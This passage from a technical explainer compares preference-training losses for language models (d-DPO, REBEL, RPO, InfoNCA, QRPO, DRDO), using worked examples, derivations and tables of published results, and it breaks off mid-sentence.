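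One can check the identity at the start of training, when *D* is the reward. With responses drawn from the reference model, the mean reward is 0.9 and the mean squared reward is 1.3, so the variance is 1.3 − 0.81 = 0.49 and the loss should be twice that, 0.98. Averaging over pairs gives the same number. A and B are drawn together with probability 0.20 and have a loss of 1, A and C with probability 0.12 and a loss of 4, and B and C with probability 0.30 and a loss of 1, so the expected loss is 0.20 + 0.48 + 0.30 = 0.98.

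The identity doesn't hold when developers select the pairs, for instance by matching the best of several responses with the worst. The loss on a selected pair is still zero only if *D* is the same for both responses, but the average loss is no longer a simple variance.

### What happens when the data cover few responses

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, but a typical preference dataset contains only two per prompt. The condition on training pairs in Theorem 1 is stricter than necessary, because a chain of pairs linking all the responses would be enough. If the loss is zero on the pairs (A, B) and (B, C), it is also zero on (A, C). But real datasets contain far too few pairs to form even such a chain.

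Suppose the data contain only the pair A and B. Proposition 6 of Fisch and colleagues covers this case: for any probability of one response, the loss determines the probability of the other, up to the limit that the two cannot exceed one together. The loss thus fixes their ratio at 0.4*e* ≈ 1.09 and has no effect on C. Two policies that satisfy it are very different:

| Response | Optimal policy | *D* | Other policy | *D* |
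|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.471 | 1.143 | 0.0052 | 5.648 |
| B | 0.433 | 1.143 | 0.0048 | 5.648 |
| C | 0.096 | 1.143 | 0.9900 | −1.194 |

Both policies have zero loss on the data, because *D* is the same for A and B. The second produces the worst response 99% of the time. Its reward minus its divergence from the reference is −1.13, compared with 1.14 for the optimal policy and 0.90 for the untrained reference model. As with IPO and soft labels, finite targets prevent the gaps from growing without limit, as they can in DPO, but do not determine where the remaining probability goes.

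In reinforcement learning theory, what is missing here is called coverage. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares training methods by the coverage they need, measured by the ratio of a policy's probability for a response to the reference model's. Global coverage means that one constant limits this ratio for every possible policy and every response. In the example the constant is 5, the ratio for a policy that always writes A. For a language model it is extremely large, because the reference gives some responses a probability close to zero. Partial coverage requires a limit only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference.

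Song and colleagues prove that DPO and IPO need global coverage to guarantee reaching the optimal policy, while online reinforcement learning needs only partial coverage. The difference comes from the KL penalty. Reinforcement learning samples from the policy during training, so if C became common, it would appear among the samples and the policy would receive both its low reward and the penalty. Offline methods never sample from the policy, and Song and colleagues show that one derived from the KL objective can even produce a policy with infinite divergence from the reference. They did not analyse d-DPO, but the result in the table has the same cause, since d-DPO's loss depends only on the responses in the dataset.

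They also propose a partial fix, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which keeps DPO's loss on the offline pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated from fresh samples that need no labels or scores. In their experiments, HyPO had a higher win rate than DPO on TL;DR and stayed closer to the reference policy. The same penalty should work equally well with d-DPO, but it would again require generating text during training.

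Shared parameters may make up for some of the missing coverage, because a language model that learns to prefer an accurate answer on one prompt will often prefer accurate answers on others. Song and colleagues show that this kind of generalisation can lead DPO to optimal responses that are absent from the data, and that without it DPO can raise the probability of poor responses.

### An offline version that rescales the rewards

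Mao, Li and colleagues (2024) used a squared loss on reward differences before Fisch and colleagues did. *Don't Forget Your Reward Values* describes their closely related method, value-based calibration (VCB). They objected that DPO and similar methods use only the order of the scores. If two responses score almost the same and a third is far worse, a method based on order can move one of the good responses towards the bad one.

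Their loss divides each reward difference by σ(*x*), the standard deviation of the rewards among the responses sampled for that prompt:

$$\left(\hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_2) - \frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\sigma(x)}\right)^2$$

This is equivalent to giving each prompt its own β, proportional to σ(*x*). Mao and colleagues use the division to stabilise training when the spread of rewards varies between prompts. But it can turn a negligible preference in an ambiguous pair into a strong one if all the responses to the prompt are about equally good. For example, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 have a standard deviation of 0.82, and rewards of 0.02, 0.01 and 0 have one of 0.0082, so both prompts give the same targets. Exact ties still have a target of zero.

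In the experiments, a fine-tuned model with 2.8 billion parameters wrote 8 responses per dialogue prompt or 16 per Reddit post from the TL;DR dataset. A reward model scored them once, and the policy trained on all the pairs of responses, with extra weight on the pairs it fitted worst. GPT-4 preferred the policy's responses to DPO's more often than the reverse, by 6.5 percentage points on dialogue and 20.9 on TL;DR. This advantage could come from the reward values, the rescaling or the extra weighting, since the comparison changes all three at once. It doesn't come from better data, because DPO trained on responses from the same pipeline, ranked by the same reward model.

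The reward model was more accurate on TL;DR (73.3%) than on dialogue (67.8%), and Mao and colleagues think this explains the larger gain on summaries. The explanation is plausible because the method uses the size of each score, but two datasets are weak evidence for a trend.

### REBEL and repeated regression

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, use the same squared loss as a form of reinforcement learning. The name is short for "regression to relative reward based RL". Each round has three steps. The current policy π_t writes a response to each prompt, and a second response comes from a base distribution μ, which can be a fixed dataset or π_t itself. A reward model scores both. The next policy then minimises

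$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right] - \big[r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big]\right)^2$$

The factor 1/η takes the place of β. The important difference from d-DPO is that π_t, the policy from the previous round, replaces the fixed reference model. If the regression is exact, each round multiplies the previous probabilities by *e*^(η*r*) and rescales them. With η = 1, the example develops as follows:

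| Response | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.471 | 0.732 | 0.886 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.433 | 0.248 | 0.110 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.096 | 0.020 | 0.003 |

The first round gives the d-DPO optimum, and three rounds give the policy that d-DPO would reach with β = 1/3. Each round's policy stays close to the previous one, but the distance from the starting model grows. Unless the reward includes a penalty for that distance, the policy moves towards always writing A. This is good if the scores are right, but if they are wrong, the policy can exploit the errors more with each round.

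Gao and colleagues prefer the moving reference because it allows stronger proofs. When a method such as Mao and colleagues' keeps pulling the policy back to its starting point, they argue, repeated updates can bounce around that point without converging. Their own guarantee doesn't require the regression to be exact for every response. If its average squared error on the training distribution is at most ε in each round, then after *T* rounds at least one of the policies has an average reward within

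$$O\!\left(\sqrt{1/T} + \sqrt{C\,\varepsilon}\right)$$

of any comparison policy. *C* is the largest ratio of the comparison policy's probability for a response to that of μ. If μ is the reference model in the example and the comparison is the d-DPO optimum, *C* is 0.471/0.20 ≈ 2.4. If μ never produced A, *C* would be infinite and the guarantee would be empty. Coverage still matters, but it now applies to the policy one hopes to match and not to every possible policy.

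On TL;DR, Gao and colleagues trained Pythia models of three sizes and had GPT-4 compare 600 of their summaries with human-written ones. These are the win rates in percent, averaged over three runs where they trained the model themselves:

| Parameters | Offline DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 42.7 | 47.2 | 51.7 | 55.1 |
| 2.8 billion | 53.7 | 63.1 | 67.4 | 70.2 |
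| 6.9 billion | 68.4 | – | 77.6 | 78.1 |

The PPO figure for the largest model comes from another paper, and the 0.5-point gap there is too small to mean much. Iterative DPO is the most informative comparison, because it differs from REBEL only in converting each reward difference into a win or a loss and applying the DPO loss. Keeping the size of the difference added 7 to 8 points. The gap between offline and iterative DPO is harder to interpret, because both the responses and the labels changed. Offline DPO trained on human labels for existing summaries, while iterative DPO trained on reward-model labels for summaries it generated itself.

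With 2.8-billion-parameter models, offline DPO's summaries scored 2.40 on the reward model, almost the same as REBEL's 2.44, but won far less often than REBEL's. The DPO policy's KL divergence from the starting model was 64, compared with 29 for REBEL. A high reward model score was a poor measure of quality for a policy that had moved so far from the starting model.

REBEL also uses fewer computing resources than PPO, which has to train a second network to predict rewards. But REBEL has to generate and score two new responses per prompt in every round, so it can't compute all the scores in advance.

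*A Unified Perspective on Reward Distillation Through Ratio Matching* (Hasanaliyev, Saereesitthipitak and Sanda, 2025), a workshop paper, derives the REBEL loss another way. Ratio matching fits the ratio of two probabilities under the policy to their ratio under a target distribution, so the normalising constant cancels. For A and B in the example, the target ratio is (0.20/0.50) × *e* ≈ 1.09. The squared difference between the logs of the policy's ratio and the target ratio is the REBEL loss, up to a factor of β². In the paper's offline test on dialogue data with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, REBEL had twice the reward margin of DPO. The margin measures how strongly the policy separates the two responses, so a wider margin does not show that the policy writes better responses.

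### Offline or on-policy pairs

"On-policy" pairs are written by the policy in training or a recent copy of it. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) counts both as on-policy. Fully online training takes new samples at every step. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes a range of options between online and offline training, in which the model that generates responses receives the policy's latest parameters every *s* steps. Training is fully online at *s* = 1 and becomes closer to offline as *s* increases.

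In theory, fresh pairs help because they improve coverage as training proceeds. According to *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026), an offline learner is limited to the information in its original data. Its error shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so halving the error takes four times as many pairs. An on-policy learner uses its first batch to find a somewhat better policy. Samples from that policy are more informative about the best one, and each later batch improves on the last.

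A second experiment by Gao and colleagues separates the effect of the responses from the effect of the loss better than the TL;DR results do. Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. DPO and the first round of REBEL then used the same pairs for training. Because the starting model is the reference in that round, it is the same method as d-DPO.

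| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.9 | 22.3 |
| DPO | 44.9 | 34.0 |
| REBEL, round 1 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| REBEL, round 2 | 50.0 | 30.4 |
| REBEL, round 3 | 49.7 | 30.0 |

Both columns are percentage scores from automated tests of chat ability, and the first adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers. (The paper's introduction gives 30.1% on AlpacaEval for a Llama-3-8B model trained with REBEL, which doesn't match this table.) Replacing labels with reward differences added 3.4 points on AlpacaEval and 0.5 on Arena-Hard. Gao and colleagues also cite a result of about 28% on AlpacaEval for DPO trained on the original UltraFeedback pairs, which other models had written. DPO trained on the model's own responses scored about 17 points higher, a gain several times larger than the one from using reward differences. The 17 points are only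 a rough estimate because the two DPO runs come from different papers and use different labels.

The later rounds, which each used fresh samples, gained a point or two on AlpacaEval and lost about four on Arena-Hard. Gao and colleagues suspect overfitting to the prompts. Most of the benefit in this experiment therefore came from a single batch of responses generated before training began. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* recommends a similar compromise, in which the model generates one batch that is then mixed with existing data. The oracle can still score everything once, which is the main practical advantage of d-DPO.

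Some recent evidence favours offline training outright. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, compared offline and online DPO using the same reward model. Offline DPO rose to about 0.6 above the baseline within 200 steps and stayed there, while online DPO remained within 0.2 of the baseline and varied more. The paper attributes this to a feedback loop in which the online policy is repeatedly optimised against the reward model on its own changing output, and so learns whatever features the reward model overrates. In the offline run, the reward model labels the data only once, so training cannot exploit new weaknesses in it.

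These results are compatible if fresh sampling helps more when the oracle is more reliable. On TL;DR, where the reward models are comparatively accurate, Gao and colleagues saw large gains from repeated sampling. With a less reliable oracle, each new batch may take the policy further from the text on which the scores are accurate. *CroCo* tested DPO rather than regression on reward differences, and regression depends on the size of the oracle's errors as well as on how often it gets the order wrong.

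## Which loss should measure the error in a reward difference?

An oracle's mistakes do more damage under some losses than under others. Let *u* again be the policy's implicit reward difference on a pair, and let Δ be the oracle's reward difference. Reward distillation as described so far uses the squared error (*u* − Δ)². The main alternative converts both differences into preference probabilities and compares those:

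$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = -\,\sigma(\Delta)\log\sigma(u) - \sigma(-\Delta)\log\sigma(-u)$$

This is the soft-label cross-entropy loss from earlier, with the oracle supplying the probability *p* = σ(Δ). NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) introduced a version called Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO), which minimises the KL divergence between the oracle's preference probability and the policy's. That divergence is the cross-entropy minus a term that depends only on the oracle, so the two losses have the same gradient.

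### Large gaps and outliers

The derivative with respect to *u* is 2(*u* − Δ) for the squared error and σ(*u*) − σ(Δ) for the cross-entropy.

| Policy's difference *u* | Oracle's difference Δ | Squared-error gradient | Cross-entropy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −2 | −0.23 |
| 0 | 5 | −10 | −0.49 |
| 3 | 5 | −4 | −0.04 |
| 5 | 10 | −10 | −0.007 |
| −5 | 5 | −20 | −0.99 |

Both gradients are zero when *u* = Δ, so a policy that could match every pair exactly would end up the same under either loss. In practice, training stops early, and the pairs share parameters, so fitting one can worsen the fit to another. Under squared error, the gradient for a gap that should move from 3 to 5 is twice as large as for one that should move from 0 to 1. Under cross-entropy, it is nearly six times smaller, because moving from 3 to 5 raises the preference probability only from 95% to 99%, while moving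 from 0 to 1 raises it from 50% to 73%.

The cross-entropy gradient never exceeds 1 in size, which limits the influence of any single pair. Suppose the policy must give ten nearly identical pairs the same gap *u*. The oracle's difference is 1 on nine of them and, wrongly, −9 on the tenth. Squared error is lowest at the mean, which is 0, so one bad score is enough to remove the preference. Cross-entropy is lowest where σ(*u*) equals the average of the ten probabilities, at *u* ≈ 0.65. If the bad score were −90, the squared-error minimum would move to −8.1, while the cross-entropy minimum would stay at about 0.65.

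The same property discards information when the large score is right. Once the policy's gap *u* reaches 5, the cross-entropy gradient is about −0.007 whether the oracle's difference is 10 or 100. At *u* = 3, DPO's gradient is −0.047, and the cross-entropy gradient is −0.041 for an oracle difference of 5 and −0.047 for one of 10. On pairs with large reward differences, cross-entropy distillation therefore behaves almost like DPO for most of training. Unlike DPO, it has a finite target, but the gradient near that target is too small to hold the policy there firmly.

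Cross-entropy penalizes small errors more heavily on ambiguous pairs. Near its minimum, it exceeds its lowest value by about ½σ(Δ)σ(−Δ)(*u* − Δ)², a weighted squared error. The factor σ(Δ)σ(−Δ) is 0.25 when the oracle's rewards are tied and 0.0066 when they differ by 5, so the same small error adds about 38 times as much loss on the tied pair. Plain squared error penalizes it equally on both pairs.

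### The scale of the scores

RPO multiplies the oracle's scores by a factor η before comparing them with the policy's implicit rewards. For squared error this adds nothing new. With *h* = *u*/β, the change in the log of the probability ratio, the loss is

$$(\beta h - \eta\Delta)^2 = \eta^2\left(\frac{\beta}{\eta}\,h - \Delta\right)^2$$

Doubling η has the same effect as halving β, apart from a constant that changes the size of the training steps.

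For cross-entropy, the ratio η/β still determines the best policy, but η also determines which pairs count as nearly certain. For a reward difference of 0.5, setting η = 1 and β = 0.01 gives a target probability of 0.62 and a target of 50 for *h*. Setting η = 10 and β = 0.1 keeps the target for *h* at 50 but raises the target probability to 0.993. At η = 100, the loss is practically the same as DPO's.

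These settings matter because a reward model's units are arbitrary. On NVIDIA's reward model, preference training raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter model from about 5.3 to between 5.4 and 5.7. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025), the ArmoRM reward model scored the starting Llama model at 0.15 and the best trained version at 0.20. A β that suits one of these reward models would be badly wrong for the other. Fisch and colleagues searched values of β from 0.01 to 100 for their DPO variants, including d-DPO. Developers can also rescale the scores within each prompt, as Mao and colleagues do, but this magnifies trivial differences.

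### A comparison with a known judge

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, tested the two losses in an experiment where the right answer was known, because NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter reward model replaced the human judge. This model labelled and scored the training data and also judged the final policies. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 models of two sizes, sampled several responses to each of 120,000 user prompts, and paired the best response with another chosen at random. A trained policy succeeded if the reward model judged it better than the fine-tuned model it started from.

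The table gives win rates in percent. "Similar" prompts come from the same source as the training prompts, and "new" ones from AlpacaEval.

| Training | 8B, similar | 8B, new | 70B, similar | 70B, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, offline pairs | 70.5 | 71.6 | 81.7 | 82.2 |
| Cross-entropy, offline pairs | 69.1 | 72.8 | 78.7 | 80.9 |
| Squared error, offline pairs | 63.3 | 62.8 | 72.1 | 73.7 |
| Cross-entropy, online, 4 responses | 78.6 | 77.9 | 85.7 | 85.5 |
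| Squared error, online, 4 responses | 77.9 | 74.8 | 78.5 | 76.1 |

The squared loss in this experiment subtracts the average reward of the other responses from each response's reward. With two responses, this is exactly the d-DPO loss. Cross-entropy beat the squared loss by 6 to 10 points offline, but DPO, which used only the order of the scores, did about as well as cross-entropy. The size of the reward differences therefore seems to have added nothing, and fitting them seems to have hurt the squared loss. Pairing the best response with a random one probably produced few near-ties, which are the pairs where a score should help most.

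In online training, the squared loss has the same gradient as REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, an established reinforcement learning method. Several 70B runs with the squared loss crashed, while every cross-entropy run remained stable and moved away from the reference model more slowly. These results fit the first table, where the squared loss has unlimited gradients.

However, the two losses were tuned over different ranges, which complicates the comparison. Offline, Sun and colleagues fixed η at 1 and tried β from 0.003 to 0.1 for squared error, so η/β ranged from 10 to about 330. For cross-entropy it ranged from 100 to 100,000. Online at 70B, the range was 33 to 1,000 for squared error and 1,000 to 10,000 for cross-entropy, overlapping only at 1,000. Squared error may have lost partly because they didn't try the more aggressive targets, set by higher η/β, with it in these runs. In the online 8B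 runs, they searched β down to 0.0001, and the two losses finished within about three points of each other. The 70B results also come from only one run per method.

The source of the reward mattered more than the choice of loss. Sun and colleagues replaced the true judge with a reward model trained on the preference pairs, which is the usual situation when the judges are people. Online win rates dropped to between 52% and 59% for both losses and both model sizes. During training, the learned reward model's scores kept rising while the true judge's scores fell.

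### Several responses at once

A prompt often has more than two scored responses. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, extend cross-entropy to *K* responses with a method called InfoNCA. They imagine that one of the *K* responses came from the optimal policy and the rest from the reference model. The reference probabilities cancel, so the chance that response *i* is the odd one out depends only on the scores:

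$$p_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}}, \qquad q_i = \frac{e^{\hat r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\hat r_j}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCA}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i\log q_i$$

The predictions *q* are computed from the policy's implicit rewards r̂, and the gradient for each response is *q_i* − *p_i*. The temperature α corresponds to 1/η. With two responses, the loss is the RPO cross-entropy, which becomes the DPO loss as α goes to zero.

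Take scores of 2, 1 and 0. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so every *q* is one third.

| Response | Score | Target, α = 1 | Gradient | Target, α = 0.1 | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.665 | −0.33 | 1.000 | −0.67 |
| B | 1 | 0.245 | +0.09 | 0.000 | +0.33 |
| C | 0 | 0.090 | +0.24 | 0.000 | +0.33 |

At α = 1, training raises the probability of A, lowers that of B slightly and lowers that of C more. At α = 0.1, it treats the mediocre response, B, the same as the worst one, C. An outlier's effect depends on whether it is high or low. Changing C's score from 0 to −100 removes C from the targets, but changing A's score to 100 puts all the weight on A and erases the difference between B and C.

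Chen and colleagues compared InfoNCA with DPO on data with four scored responses per prompt. InfoNCA scored 7.63 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and ordinary DPO scored 7.34. In direct comparisons with ordinary DPO, InfoNCA won 56.9% of the time and DPO with three pairs per prompt won 58.1%, although the three-pair version scored only 7.22 on MT-Bench. Much of the gain in direct comparisons may therefore come from using the extra responses, with or without their scores. In offline training, Sun and colleagues found no significant benefit from using four responses instead of two.

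Because InfoNCA depends only on differences between implicit rewards, it leaves the winner's absolute probability undetermined, as DPO does. Chen and colleagues observed the same fall in likelihood with both methods. Their second loss, NCA, adds a separate target for each response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[p_i\log\sigma(\hat r_i) + \tfrac{1}{K}\log\sigma(-\hat r_i)\Big]$$

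The first term raises r̂ and the second lowers it. They balance at r̂ = log(*K p_i*), which is 0.69, −0.31 and −1.31 for A, B and C. The best response always has *p_i* of at least 1/*K*, so its target probability is never below its reference probability. In the reported tests, NCA kept preferred responses from losing probability and did better than DPO on mathematics and coding.

### One score at a time

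A loss on a single response has to deal with the normalising constant that cancels in pairs. The direct version is

$$\Big(r(x,y) - \beta\log Z(x) - \hat r(x,y)\Big)^2$$

If *Z* is known, the single-score loss removes a weakness of d-DPO. In the earlier three-response example, a policy that wrote the worst response 99% of the time still had zero d-DPO loss on the pair A and B. Its single-score loss is about 20 on each of A and B, because both are far less probable than they should be. On real data, however, the training responses have tiny probabilities even under a good policy, so fixing those probabilities still leaves most of the distribution unconstrained.

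*Z*(*x*) is the average of *e*^(*r*/β) over the reference model's responses, and estimating it by sampling is infeasible when β is small. Suppose the scores follow a standard normal distribution and β = 0.1. The responses that contribute most to the average then have scores around ten standard deviations above the mean, and a sample of any realistic size contains none of them. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a reasonable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples.

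Their solution, Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), replaces each score with its rank. The quantile reward *R_q* is the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher than the response in question. If the scores are continuous, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original distribution, and the constant has an exact formula:

$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt = \beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{QRPO}} = \big(R_q - \beta\log Z - \hat r\big)^2$$

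At β = 0.1, β log *Z* is 0.77. The loss then sets these targets:

| Quantile reward | Target for r̂ | Target probability relative to reference | Gradient at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.23 | 10 times | −0.46 |
| 0.90 | 0.13 | 3.7 times | −0.26 |
| 0.77 | 0 | unchanged | 0 |
| 0.50 | −0.27 | 0.07 times | +0.54 |
| 0 | −0.77 | 0.0005 times | +1.54 |

A typical response from the reference model has to become much rarer, and the push against the worst response is more than three times as strong as the push towards the best. No response ranks above 1, so an extreme score cannot produce an extreme target. The target doesn't depend on the oracle's units, but it also doesn't depend on how far apart the oracle's scores are. If all the responses to a prompt are about equally good, QRPO still spreads them across the full range from 0 to 1, much as Mao and colleagues' rescaling does.

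The ranks also have to be estimated, but this takes far fewer samples. Matrenok and colleagues used between 1 and 20 reference responses per prompt. Using more steadily improved results when the reference model had written the training responses, but hardly helped when a stronger model had written them. In the main comparison they used one for the Magpie-Air dataset, whose responses come from a stronger model, and three for UltraFeedback. With a single reference response, *R_q* can only be 0 or 1, because it is the result of one comparison with a sample from the reference model. Over many prompts these results average out to the true rank.

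They trained 225 models with each of four methods, all using the same oracle for chat. SimPO, one of the four, learns from labels and uses the average log-probability per token in place of an implicit reward. Another is REBEL with a fixed reference model, which makes it d-DPO. The first four columns show length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores. The last column shows the share of tests passed on LeetCode programming problems, which is also the reward for those problems.

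| Method | Llama, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Mistral, UltraFeedback | Llama, LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.7 | 39.4 | 42.1 | 38.8 | 30.2 |
| SimPO | 49.2 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 38.8 | 22.3 |
| REBEL | 46.3 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.5 | 26.1 |
| QRPO | 50.6 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 38.8 | 32.7 |

QRPO was first or tied for first in every column, at most about three points ahead of the runner-up. Squared error on raw reward differences tied with DPO once and did worse four times. This agrees with Sun and colleagues but not with Mao and colleagues or Gao and colleagues, who found gains over DPO. Different reward scales could explain part of the disagreement, because squared error is so sensitive to them, but the groups also used different models, data and oracles.

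### The Kimi loss

The methods that trained the Kimi language models also fit single scores with a squared error, but they approximate the constant. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, analyse this family. Each loss subtracts a baseline *b*(*x*) from the reward and fits the result to the policy's change since the last update of the reference, π_t:

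$$\left(r(x,y) - b(x) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^2$$

The exact baseline is β log *Z*(*x*), and the mean reward of the sampled responses is a convenient substitute. In the three-response example with rewards 2, 1 and 0, the mean reward under the reference model is 0.90, while the exact baseline is 0.92 at β = 10, 1.14 at β = 1 and 1.84 at β = 0.1. The mean is therefore a good substitute when the pull towards the reference is strong and each update is small. When the pull is weak, the mean is too low, so the target probabilities add up to more than 1 (1.28 at β = 1).

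Small updates can still take the policy far from its starting point if the reference moves with it. Huang and colleagues prove that basic policy-gradient training can fail with a fixed reference, even when the starting model produces a best response about once in six attempts. In their constructed example, the average reward rises while the probability of the best response becomes exponentially small, after which learning almost stops. Resetting the reference to the latest policy avoids this collapse. Their guarantees cover both Kimi baselines and an on-policy version of REBEL, so either way of handling the constant can work in principle. The proofs assume a simplified policy with fixed features, trained on fresh samples from the policy, and do not extend to a fixed offline dataset.

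### Length

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so implicit rewards grow with length. If training raises every token's log-probability by 0.01 relative to the reference, a 100-token response gains 1 and a 500-token response gains 5, before multiplying by β. A long response can therefore meet any reward target with a smaller change per token. Length normalisation divides the implicit reward by the number of tokens, which makes both gains 0.01. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) uses length-normalised rewards in label-based losses.

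For QRPO, developers can instead divide β by the response's length, both in the implicit reward and in the constant. With β = 0.1 for every response, the log-probability of a median-quality response should fall by 2.7 whatever its length, which is 0.054 per token over 50 tokens and 0.0054 over 500. If β is 5 divided by the length, the target fall is still 0.054 per token over 50 tokens but becomes 0.091 over 500. However, the formula for *Z* assumes one β for all responses to a prompt. If β varies with length, the target probabilities are guaranteed to sum to one only when scores are unrelated to length.

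Normalisation does not remove an oracle's bias towards long answers. ArmoRM's developers trained it to counteract that bias. Matrenok and colleagues found little relation between length and implicit reward in policies trained on ArmoRM's scores with QRPO or REBEL. Policies trained with DPO or SimPO on labels from the same scores favoured longer responses, although SimPO's responses were shorter overall. The researchers suspect that converting scores to labels loses the correction. This could happen if length often determines which of two nearly tied responses scores higher, since a label treats a tiny difference in score the same as a large one.

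### Released models

NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct with DPO and then with three rounds of the cross-entropy form of RPO. During DPO, the developers saw good winners lose probability along with the losers. They also thought DPO was "unlearning" losers that were only slightly worse than the winners. For RPO, they fixed η at 1, searched β between 0.001 and 1, and added a very small supervised term on the winners. Each round started from the previous round's policy and used it as the reference.

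| Test | After DPO | RPO, round 1 | RPO, round 2 | RPO, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (conversation) | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |

All four scores were higher after the RPO stage than after DPO, and most of the gain on instruction-following came in the first round. But the RPO stage also used 300,000 examples instead of DPO's 160,000, filtered them less strictly, and updated the reference three times. NVIDIA reports no run that continued with DPO under the same conditions. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, three rounds of offline DPO raised an 8B model's win rate from 68% to 76% and then 83%, so repeated rounds can produce large gains without reward differences.

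*Apertus* (2025) chose length-normalised QRPO to train the open multilingual model Apertus on responses from other models and from the reference model. It found that length normalisation consistently improved both QRPO and DPO.

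## How does DRDO learn from rewards and preferences at once?

d-DPO and its relatives fit the policy's probabilities to an oracle's scores and ignore the labels, while DPO does the opposite. DRDO uses both in every training step by applying them to different outputs of the same model. The labels train the probabilities with which the student writes text. The oracle's scores train a reward head, a second output that developers discard when training ends.

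### Training the oracle

To build the teacher oracle, Nath and colleagues take a language model, keep the layer that predicts the next token, and add a reward head beside it. They then minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{oracle}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\lambda)\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big) + \lambda\log\pi_{\text{oracle}}(y_w\mid x)\big], \qquad \lambda = 0.01$$

The first part is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, and the second is supervised fine-tuning on the winner. (The paper calls this weight α, but uses the same letter for a different constant in the DRDO loss.)

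The idea of training a reward model to keep predicting text comes from Yang and colleagues, who found that it helps the model generalise to unfamiliar preferences. The reward and text-prediction heads read the same internal state. Training on ranking alone could distort that state to fit quirks of the training pairs, and the language term limits this distortion. Nath and colleagues found that their own oracles also generalised better with the term.

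Even with a weight of 0.01, the language term can add more to the loss than ranking does. If the winner of the bread pair has a log-probability of −40, the language term adds 0.40, compared with 0.31 from ranking. But it influences the model less than its size suggests, because raising the log-probability by 1 lowers the loss by only 0.01, while widening the reward difference from 1 to 2 lowers it by about 0.18.

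### One training step

The student starts as the fine-tuned policy with its own new reward head. In Phi-3-Mini, one of the models in the experiments, this head has 0.003% as many parameters as the layer that predicts tokens, because it outputs one number instead of one for each of about 32,000 tokens.

For each pair, the frozen oracle supplies the reward difference Δ, here the winner's score minus the loser's, which developers can compute beforehand as in d-DPO. The student then reads both responses. Its reward head gives them scores *s_w* and *s_l*, and its language head gives their log-probabilities *z_w* and *z_l*. The loss on the pair is

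$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DRDO}} = \big(\Delta - (s_w - s_l)\big)^2 \;-\; \alpha\,(1-p_w)^{\gamma}\,\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{1-\pi(y_l\mid x)}, \qquad p_w = \sigma(z_w - z_l)$$

The squared term is reward distillation on the reward head. The rest is the preference term, with α = 0.1 and γ = 2. Each training step updates both heads and the layers they share. Nath and colleagues write the reward head's scores as r̂, which Rafailov and colleagues use for the implicit reward. DRDO's regression therefore looks like d-DPO's, but it trains the reward head, not the implicit reward.

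In the bread example, the oracle scores A at 2.0 and B at 1.0, so Δ is 1.0. Suppose the new head starts by scoring them 0.3 and 0.1. The regression loss is then (1.0 − 0.2)² = 0.64. Suppose also that A, a long explanation, has a log-probability of −40, and B, a short and lazy answer, has −12. Then *p_w* = σ(−28) is practically 0, so the factor (1 − *p_w*)² is practically 1. The preference term is 0.1 × 40 = 4.0, and the total loss is 4.64. The calculation uses neither β nor a reference model.

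Nath and colleagues trained each student for 1,000 steps of 64 pairs. That is about one pass through the 61,000 pairs of UltraFeedback, but more than six passes through each of the 10,000-pair subsets of TL;DR that they used to study ambiguity. On those subsets, a student sees every label repeatedly. (Their table of settings lists 20 steps instead, perhaps left over from a trial run.)

### What the regression can teach the policy

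Nath and colleagues describe DRDO as distilling rewards directly into the policy. The gradient of the regression shows a less direct route. With θ standing for the layers that both heads share,

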